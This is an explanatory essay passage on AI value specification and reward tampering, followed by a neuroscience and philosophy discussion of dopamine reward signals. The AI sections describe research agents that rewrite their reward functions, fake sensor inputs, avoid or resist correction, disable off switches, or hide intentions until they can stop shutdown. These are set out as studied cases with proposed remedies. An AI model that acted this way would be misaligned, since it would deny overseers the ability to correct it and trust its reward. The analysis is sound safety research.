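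A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and some electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it. It can also require a judgement about values. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so an agent that has just discovered neutrons has to decide whether diamonds made of it count. The original definition gives no answer, because it was written before anyone knew the difference. An agent may also change how it represents diamonds to be more efficient, long before it discovers any new physics.

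De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not fundamental, its goal may no longer be well defined. He notes that an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts avoids such a crisis, because its possible percepts stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. He rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent that values only percepts is also open to the delusion box. Defining its goal on states of the world gives it a reason to avoid the box, but the goal may then lose its meaning when the agent changes its theory.

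De Blanc's solution is to translate. A function φ takes each state of the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′),

where the sum runs over the old states s′. To choose φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

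He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

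This is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal, so a goal defined on percepts would have given the same answer. A goal that the agent can't see directly is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same method would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is right for the middle position depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second position. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

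One commenter on the Arbital article thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to write the goal directly into the agent's model. If the agent instead learns what "diamond" means from language and experience, its beliefs about what the word refers to should adjust as its physics improves. Human chemists went through several theories of matter without losing track of diamonds. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about names. A fixed definition works like a description in Frege and Russell's theory, and fails if nothing fits it. On the causal theory, "diamond" refers to whatever the first samples were made of, so new physics can correct people's beliefs about diamonds without changing what the word refers to.

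That is a good reason not to write the definition by hand, but the agent still has to learn the right referent. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. But a picture's causes include the stone, the light, the lens and the photographer, so the distality problem recurs inside the model. The commenter agrees that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

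### The pointers problem

In the cases so far, the designers knew what they wanted, and the difficulty was in the agent's model. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's own goals have the same difficulty. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables that people infer from their senses rather than observe directly. But people want the things themselves to go well, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they had.

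Wentworth imagines an AI that learns someone's values by having them rank possible worlds from pictures. If a genocide is taking place in a distant country but none of the pictures show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. When the pictures do show mass graves, it is usually in a news report, and the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news. It would then have learned what affects the person's estimate of a world, when the person wanted it to learn what makes a world good.

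Some of the variables may have no true value, which would limit the obvious remedy of making the AI pursue their true values. For example, somebody might want ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies or frustrates that wish. Wentworth therefore asks what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world, or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model will share its mistakes, while one that relies on a better model may find nothing in it that the person's values refer to.

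People's behaviour doesn't settle whether they care about a thing or about their estimate of it, because their choices depend on the estimate and look the same either way. Someone can also care about the happiness of a stranger whom none of their actions will ever affect, and their behaviour then contains no evidence that they care.

Wentworth thinks at least some of these variables do correspond to something. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps predict what others will be like. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern, so an AI could probably find out what people mean by "tree" even if it represented trees differently. The concept of a ghost has no such pattern. What an AI should do for someone who cares about ghosts depends on what that person would want after learning that there aren't any, and the person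 may not know.

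## When the agent can change its own reward function

An agent that can edit its own reward function can interpret "maximise reward" in two ways. It can evaluate the future with its current reward function, as Dewey's observation-utility agent does, or with whatever reward function it will have then. The first interpretation removes the motive to rewrite the function, but it can also give the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in it.

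Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is +1 or −1. The agent can switch either θ by stepping on a particular tile.

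### One plan, two scores

A simplified version has one diamond and three rocks. The reward depends only on what is in the goal area at the end, minus 0.1 for each extra step. At the start, each diamond earns +1 and each rock −1, as the designers intended. Changing θ_rock to +1 takes one extra step.

| Plan | Score by the function then running | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the diamond | 1 | 1 |
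| Switch θ_rock, then collect everything | 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 | 1 − 3 − 0.1 = −2.1 |

An agent that goes by the middle column edits the function and fills the goal area with rocks. An agent that goes by the last column collects the diamond. Let Sₜ be the state at step t, Θₜ the function running at that step and m the last step. At step k, the two agents maximise

- function then running: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)
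- present function: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues call the second objective current-reward-function optimisation. They think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem and propose this solution, when he was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code.

The agent must be able to apply its current reward function to futures it only imagines. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, gave an agent this access in a similar grid. It learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and the current reward description determined which one it maximised. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward. The agent with access to the function did not tamper and did much better at collecting diamonds.

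*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates an extreme consequence of the standard reading with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent set its own utility function to "return 1". If the agent scores each future by the utility function it would have at that time, this edit is optimal whatever happens on the board, because no other plan could score higher. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting its new score. Like Cohen's agent, it would have reason to hide its intention until it could stop people from switching it off, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

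An agent that uses its present reward function to judge the edit rejects it, because after the edit it would no longer try to win. But the proof doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to report false wins. The present function would still give those reports full reward, so tampering with a function's inputs needs a different remedy.

### Finding motives in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these agents with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

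An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it is able to and the change would bring it more reward. The diagram must therefore contain a path of arrows from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. A standard agent's first action A₁ can reach the reward R₂ by two paths:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the agent moves a diamond, which changes the reward.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂: the agent edits the function, which changes the reward.

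If the agent uses its current reward function, every reward it considers depends on Θ₁, which was set before A₁. No arrow leads from A₁ to Θ₁, so the second path disappears.

If the diagram includes every real causal link, a missing path proves that the agent lacks a motive, but a path doesn't prove that the agent has one, because the effect along it might be zero.

### Will the agent accept a correction?

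Now suppose the designers made a mistake, and the current reward function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The shortest route to the rocks passes a user who will correct the function. Avoiding the user takes one extra step.

An agent that applies its present reward function still has to predict what it will do after the correction. It will collect the diamond, which the present function scores at −1. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of change in plans time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent takes this change into account when it plans, whereas a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always pursue its present function.

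| Agent | Expected score if it passes the user | Expected score if it avoids the user |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | −1 | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |
| TI-ignoring | 3 | 2.9 |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent walks past the user, receives the correction, and then collects the diamond, as the designers wanted. It didn't intend to accept a correction, but it had no reason to spend effort avoiding one. A standard agent would set both parameters to +1 and collect everything.

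In the diagram, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ gives the TI-considering agent a motive to influence its later reward function. Its first action affects that function, which affects its later action and so the resulting state, which the agent evaluates with its first reward function. Removing the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ gives the TI-ignoring agent, which has no motive to change or preserve its reward function.

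These conclusions assume that both agents' reward functions are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not which function is installed. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might edit the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

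Each variant has drawbacks. The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but it also resists correction by its designers. According to the earlier paper on self-modification, such an agent may also switch off its own ability to learn values or to explore, if either lowers its expected score. Designers can correct the TI-ignoring agent, but it won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. It may also waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and then removing them after a correction.

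The choice of learning algorithm can determine whether an agent resists being overridden, even if nobody intended it to. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines agents whose supervisor can override their actions. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take its own best action next, so expected overrides don't affect what it learns. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward do account for the reward they would lose to overrides, and can learn to hide from the supervisor or disable an off switch. But an agent that ignores overrides also fails to avoid damaging itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, for similar reasons, Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring (time-inconsistency-ignoring), meaning that it disregards how a change to its reward function would alter its later behavior.

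Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a goal under which an agent prefers to accept corrections. The agent first gets a way to refuse any update without losing reward. Its new reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have under the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. Suppose an agent would originally get a reward of 1 by going straight to a target and refusing any request to shut down, or 0.9 by first pressing a button that blocks such requests. Under the new goal, going straight there and accepting a shutdown scores 1 + δ, while pressing the button and accepting scores only 0.9 + δ. The agent therefore takes the direct route and stops if someone asks it to. However, if blocking updates didn't reduce its reward, the new goal would give the agent no reason to avoid blocking them.

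### Learning which function the designers intended

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't anticipate corrections, so it can do things that it would avoid if it knew its goal might change. An agent can instead be designed to plan for what it will learn about the intended function, but it may then interfere with the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it might steer the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy, or refuse to learn. The paper calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it in this way. It calls a process "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment, and every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

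In direct learning, one of two uninfluenceable designs that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent treats the intended function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. Its only motive for influencing the feedback is to make it more informative, but that could include forcefully interrogating the user. The designers have to specify how feedback relates to the intended function, and the agent can't check their specification because it never observes that function. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

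In the counterfactual design, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function, so it gains nothing by manipulating the real user. It can learn to make this prediction from experience if the user's behaviour is stable enough. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

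Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The user could then replace a faulty learning process with one that always returns the installed reward function, and the agent would have no motive to resist.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

None of this stops an agent from tampering with its reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One tile lets the agent add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves. The agent can cover its view with fakes and then go to the goal area for maximum reward. Applying the present function doesn't prevent this, because the function never changes.

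Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reward function's input beyond the range the designers intended. Turning a camera keeps the relationship within that range, but holding a picture in front of it does not, even though the camera still accurately records whatever is there. The designers therefore have to decide which features matter and how much variation to allow before anyone can say what counts as tampering.

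One remedy is a history-based reward, which takes the agent's whole record of actions and observations as input. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based function that rewards the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, moving right and then stopping. This construction isn't much use in practice, because designers who knew the right policy could program the agent to follow it.

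The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea of calculating utility from the agent's model of the world. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, which summarises what the agent has inferred from its past actions and observations. An agent that knows it taped a diamond to the lens can believe that the goal area is empty. Adding a fifth fake clears the agent's view, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations.

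This remedy requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, a model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses only the numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. A TI-considering agent might resist further training of its model to prevent this. A TI-ignoring agent with a fixed reward function and a private model would not. In either case, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, because beliefs can't contain information that the history lacks.

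### When any reward may be false

All of these remedies assume that something can be trusted, such as the user's feedback or the agent's early observations. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because no policy can guarantee good performance when there are no limits on how observed rewards may differ from true ones, as Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017.

As with the robot in the shower, richer feedback helps when it lets the agent learn about one state from another. The sources differ in how well they do this:

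- In inverse reinforcement learning, a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. If the agent misreads those actions in one place, it may conclude that the person wants to be there, and stay.
- Stories can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear them in many places, so accurate accounts can outvote corrupt ones.
- A supervisor can carefully evaluate distant states while the agent is back in a laboratory that the designers know to be safe.

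Where such cross-checks aren't available, a quantilizing agent limits the damage by choosing at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most q of N states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. In a small grid with several good tiles worth 0.9 and one worthless tile that appeared to be worth 1, a Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.009. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward, and its true average was 0.77.

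Another way to weaken the theorem is to restrict the kind of corruption. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that takes one action while asking the user about another, drawn independently from the same policy. The user's answer trains only the action the agent asked about. Suppose the user's approval is 1 for work and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to all feedback. An ordinary agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it presses the button, so it learns to press. If the decoupled agent presses the button half the time, its feedback averages 6 when it asks about work and 5 when it asks about the button, so it learns to work.

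The method works because the tampering raises every answer equally. It isn't guaranteed to work if the agent can make the user approve of one particular action. Within this restriction, the results held in a simulated 3D environment, where standard agents tampered and decoupled agents did not.

### Reward as evidence about a utility function

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead restricts what the agent may do. In value reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the true utility function and uses the reward to learn about it. B(r | s) is the probability the agent assigns to observing reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability it assigns to s really being worth r, given its current beliefs about the utility function.

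In their chess example, the agent considers two utility functions:

| Outcome | u₁ (probability 2/3) | u₂ (probability 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Agent loses | −1 | 1 |

Without a restriction, the agent chooses to lose and sets its sensor to always read 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only under u₂, so the agent becomes certain of u₂ and values the loss at 1. It has manipulated the evidence to support the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximising agent does.

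The restriction allows an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it expects a reading of 1 with certainty but believes the probability that a loss is really worth 1 is only 1/3. These probabilities differ, so the action is forbidden. If it loses with a working sensor, both probabilities are 1/3, so the action is allowed. Its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

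Under this restriction, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the utility function in any particular direction. The value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum covers states s and utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge. The decision to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

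The designers don't need to list every way of tampering, but B and C must agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B in a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. In a toy experiment with ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. Knowing that these states are free of tampering is the same kind of outside knowledge as knowing that the laboratory is safe in the corrupted-reward model.

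The restriction doesn't catch every broken sensor. A sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position passes the test because both utility functions assign that position a value of 0. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem.

### An agent with an explicit objective

These results concern agents that compare possible futures using an objective written into their design. Such an agent uses its reward function to plan, so its behaviour changes if it evaluates futures with its present function instead of its future one. Everitt and colleagues say they address only the objective that the training process sets, not what a trained model might come to pursue if it is itself an optimiser. An ordinary learned policy may never use the reward function when it acts, so designers can't simply specify which version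 it should use.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The paper's agent learns a model of its reward and an estimate of future value. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores the two resulting policies using its current estimates. It keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. In one test, a switch raised the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent went after the rocks, while the paper's agent continued to prefer diamonds. Across seven tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

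The method needs initial training data that contains no successful cheating. When the researchers left out this early training in a test, the agent cheated as an ordinary agent would. In a task where a bucket made every tile look like a watered tomato, the agent avoided the trick only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. The agent's current estimates can also be wrong from the start. For example, if it has already learned to value the targets in a boat race, it will accept experiences that teach it to circle and hit them.

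Commenters on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagree about whether planning with present values solves the general problem. One argues that a cleaning robot that plans this way would not tamper with its camera or reward function, because doing so would leave more rubbish on the floor. Another replies that learning agents already choose actions using their present value estimates, and that those estimates might be high for tampering. For example, if engineers built the estimates from a language model, a plan might be rated highly because it included the claim that typing a certain command would feel amazingly good.

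## Reward signals in the brain: what they represent

Engineers can say what they meant a robot's reward to represent, but nobody designed the reward signals in an animal's brain, so if those signals represent anything, it must be for some other reason. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how one such signal works, but philosophers disagree about whether it represents food, acquired goals, other states of the brain or something the brain estimates.

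### A mouse, a sound and some cheese

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese. A standard way to model what it learns is the temporal-difference (TD) update, which compares the value V(s) of a situation s with what happens next. Leaving out the discount rate, the update is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s′ is the next situation, r is the reward on reaching it, α is a step size and δ is the prediction error. At first the sound means nothing to the mouse, so V(sound) is 0. The cheese brings a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so δ is 1. If α is 0.5, V(sound) rises to 0.5. On the next trial δ is only 0.5, and V(sound) rises to 0.75. After many trials it is close to 1.

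Once the mouse has learned this, the formula predicts the following errors. The sound comes without warning, so the silence before it has a value of 0.

| What happens | δ at the sound | δ when the cheese is due |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, then cheese | +1 | 0 |
| Cheese without the sound | No sound | +1 |
| Sound, but no cheese | +1 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about a philosophy paper of the same name, explains the recordings. The monkeys were used to getting fruit juice about a second after a cue such as a flash of light. When juice came without the cue, the neurons fired more. When the cue came first, they responded to the cue and not to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped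 at the moment it was due. A signal of pleasure or of reward itself should have responded to the juice whether or not the monkey expected it.

Starkweather and Uchida's *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors* calls the match between TD errors and dopamine recordings exceptional, but it isn't perfect. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that some findings don't fit the TD model and that the field needs testable alternatives. Another article in the magazine describes a proposal that each dopamine neuron responds to its own narrow range of cues.

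Even on the standard account, dopamine corresponds to the reward prediction error (δ), not to the reward itself (r). What the error represents is therefore a separate question from what the reward represents.

### What a prediction error is about

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that prediction errors represent something about other representations. The blog post illustrates the idea with a price tag. Saying that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag describes the tag but not its content, while saying "that's more than I was planning on spending" is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content. Under Shea's test, a signal is a metarepresentation only if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation.

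On the mouse's second trial, V(sound) is 0.5 and the cheese produces an error of 0.5. According to Shea, this error has two contents. It indicates that the mouse's estimate was 0.5 lower than the reward it got, and it instructs the brain to raise the estimate in proportion. The mouse doesn't need a concept of an estimate for the error to have these contents.

Shea also considers whether the signal might have a simpler content, such as "this was better than usual". The early trials count against that suggestion. Cheese has followed the sound every time, so the cheese on the second trial is exactly as good as usual, yet δ is positive. If the signal meant "better than usual", it would be false throughout learning even though the mouse's brain was working properly.

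A reading that keeps only the instruction, "raise this number", is harder to rule out, because the instruction alone accounts for everything that happens to V(sound). Egan makes a related criticism of Shea's later, more general theory of representation in *Content is pragmatic*, arguing that the theory settles exactly what a state represents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations, and that cognitive science doesn't strictly need such content for its explanations.

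δ does not refer directly to cheese on either reading. As the blog post notes, the algorithm's predictions are predictions of reward only because of how the algorithm is connected to the world and to the rest of the system. That connection goes through r.

### Innate signals or acquired goals?

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk from May 2026, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that reward has two roles in reinforcement learning. It provides the signal that updates value estimates, which suggests that in animals it is something simple and innate. It is also what the agent is ultimately trying to get. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of finding one thing in us that fills both roles "the puzzle of reward".

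Nativists identify reward with the innate signals triggered by primary reinforcers, which are food, sex and bodily harm. Secondary reinforcers, such as a $20 bill or a sound that predicts cheese, gain value by predicting primary ones. This fits the TD update well, but de Font-Reaulx raises two objections. If innate signals are all we ultimately want, then science and love are only means of getting them, as in the old theory that people want nothing but pleasure. And if the signal itself is the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Yet we regard similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as pathological, and we can resist it when we reflect.

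Nativists can answer much of the objection about science and love by adding more innate drives to their list. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes argues that people have innate drives related to sociality, morality, norm-following and self-image, and that the brain's reward function responds partly to what the person is thinking. Love may then be rewarding without leading to food or sex. A longer list doesn't solve the problem of the button, though, because a well-placed electrode might produce those signals too.

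On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a mathematical conjecture or seeing their children flourish. This matches how we usually explain people's actions. But de Font-Reaulx points out that people seem to learn such goals, and learning requires some standard of success. If the standard is another acquired goal, we have to ask how that one was learned, and so on. The aim of proving a conjecture also works very differently in the mind from a response to calories.

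De Font-Reaulx's *Two Notions of a Goal* separates target states from success metrics. Eating an ice cream might be a target state, and the success metric is the quantity the agent uses to judge whether eating it is worthwhile. De Font-Reaulx agrees with Alex Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but thinks Turner's account is incomplete for animals that keep learning all their lives. Such an animal has to choose between a food it already likes and an unfamiliar one that might be better. To compare them, it needs a common measure of success, which merely reinforcing old habits doesn't supply.

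### How a football team becomes rewarding

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada gives an account of how people acquire goals that avoids the regress, using the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A child is born with a disposition to become attached to certain kinds of things, not with a reward for Lions victories. Watching the Lions offers camaraderie with Dad and friends, along with displays of athleticism, and through these the child becomes attached to the team. The Lions are now a "reward object", an object in the world that is a source of reward signals in the head.

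This differs from ordinary secondary reinforcement. The difference would show if the fan moved to another city and watched every game alone. If the Lions mattered only because they predicted good company, each game would produce a negative prediction error, and the team's value would fall towards zero. If the fan were attached to the team, a victory would produce a reward of its own, so the value could last. Many fans seem to keep caring, although a nativist could say that the athleticism is enough to explain this.

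Sripada suggests that latent variable learning, which infers a hidden cause behind many separate experiences, gives a decent first account of attachment. Here the hidden cause is a team, the Lions. But those experiences have other common causes, such as the television and Dad's enthusiasm, so the distality problem arises here too. The account explains how an outside object could become the source of a reward signal, but it does not explain why that object is the Lions rather than the broadcast.

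### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution to the puzzle, called evidentialism, is that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the mind represents and tries to obtain. The analogy is to seeing how far away something is. An object produces a signal on the retina, which the brain uses to update its representation of the object's distance, not of the retina. Similarly, cheese produces a reward signal, which updates an estimate of how valuable cheese is rather than a representation of the signal itself.

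Other information can also change the estimate. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without tasting it. This is suggestive, but nativists can explain it too. The label might make the person expect to feel ill or unattractive later, and innate signals could penalise both.

To make the view precise, de Font-Reaulx modifies the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and reaching s′. The agent never sees θ or u_θ. It receives an observation o, whose probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ) depends on θ, and updates its beliefs b by Bayes' rule:

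b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b_old(θ)

The agent then estimates long-term value by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by its beliefs about θ. If its model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, those beliefs concentrate on the true θ.

Commenting online as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx describes ordinary TD learning as a special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. But a simple learner doesn't need Bayes' rule. It can put o into the TD update where r used to be, and its estimates will still converge if the signal is right on average:

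E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′), for the true θ.

Suppose cheese is worth 1, but the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, V(sound) settles at 1. The proof applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state.

The condition fails if the signal is biased, and a signal can be misspecified in this way without any tampering. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and produces a signal of 0.4, while a doughnut is worth 0.2 and produces a signal of 1. The learner's estimates will settle at 0.4 and 1, so it will prefer doughnuts, and more meals will only make those estimates more stable.

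A Bayesian eater could do better, but only if its model allowed for the possibility that the signal tracks sugar and it had another source of information about health, because it couldn't tell from taste alone whether a doughnut was valuable or the signal was biased. The brain may have information beyond taste. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports a newly described pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, helping the brain to associate flavours with nutrients. A signal tied to nutrients is a better guide to health than one tied to sweetness, though sugar is itself a nutrient and too much nutritious food can be unhealthy.

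Calling the simple learner's input "evidence" instead of "reward" doesn't change what it learns, just as renaming `room_is_clean` to `f17` doesn't. Evidentialism predicts different behaviour only if the agent can question the signal.

### Would a rational agent press the button?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about what it wants. A manufactured signal is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

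Consider a button that sends a signal of 10 to the brain, while cheese is worth 1. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that being stimulated really is worth 10, and a 95% chance that it is worth nothing. What it does depends on how it handles the signal:

- If it knows that the wire delivers 10 either way, pressing the button teaches it nothing and its belief stays at 5%. Pressing has an expected value of 0.5, so it eats the cheese.
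- If it doesn't know about the wire, it might think a signal of 10 is 100 times as likely if stimulation is valuable. One accidental press raises its belief from 5% to 84%, and it keeps pressing.
- If it is a simple TD learner, repeated presses move V(button) towards 10, and it prefers the button to the cheese.

De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds for an agent that understands where its signal comes from, but not for the simple learner that makes evidentialism compatible with standard TD learning. Even an agent that understands this would press the button if it had started out 20% confident that stimulation was valuable, since pressing would have an expected value of 2. Value reinforcement learning, which also treats reward as evidence, needed an explicit restriction on the agent's actions to prevent tampering.

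People can sometimes discount a signal in this way. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe someone who enjoys a dish called escamoles, then learns that it is made of ant larvae. The person feels disgust and values the dish less. On reflection, they realise that their built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouth would produce disgust whatever they valued, so they partly reverse the change. Lorell compares this to learning that the sprinklers were on last night, which makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain.

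Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to drugs in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. If half of a television screen turns blue, you conclude that the television is faulty, not that half of the object it shows has become a blue square. Likewise, they think interference with the reward signal explains a drug rush better than a sudden change in values does. One commenter objects that some people simply say the drug is awesome and plan to take it again. The commenter thinks those who say it "hacks" their reward system may have come to dislike the idea of themselves taking it, perhaps for social reasons, before deciding that the urge wasn't really theirs. If so, discounting the signal would result from the person's motives rather than correct them. Another commenter suspects that a toddler who suddenly understood how reward works would pursue the signal itself.

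### What the signal is evidence of

Evidence has to be evidence of something. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a scalar that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. This definition doesn't require that anything in the world be valuable. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and we can explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question.

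That is enough to explain why Kurt might refuse a drug that causes religious visions, since he only has to believe that such visions aren't signs of holiness. But it isn't enough for the result that estimates converge to the true values. If there is no fact about what is holy, Kurt's estimates have nothing to converge to, and no signal is biased or unbiased. The sugar example makes sense only because we stipulated that basic value was healthy eating.

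De Font-Reaulx takes a firmer position in the abstract of a dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, defending "externalism", the view that rational agents represent value as existing independently of themselves and do not determine an option's value any more than they determine its weight. De Font-Reaulx also suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret certain signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. That would give the signals a standard to be judged by, but evolution did this tuning under earlier conditions and selected for reproduction, which isn't always good for the individual.

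Wentworth and Lorell instead propose that a person's values are real to the extent that the reward signals in their brain can be compactly described as coming from one consistent valuation. This is partly an empirical claim, and they accept that it would be false if the signals had no such pattern. They compare values to Harry Potter, who exists only in books and films, but there is still plenty to learn about him.

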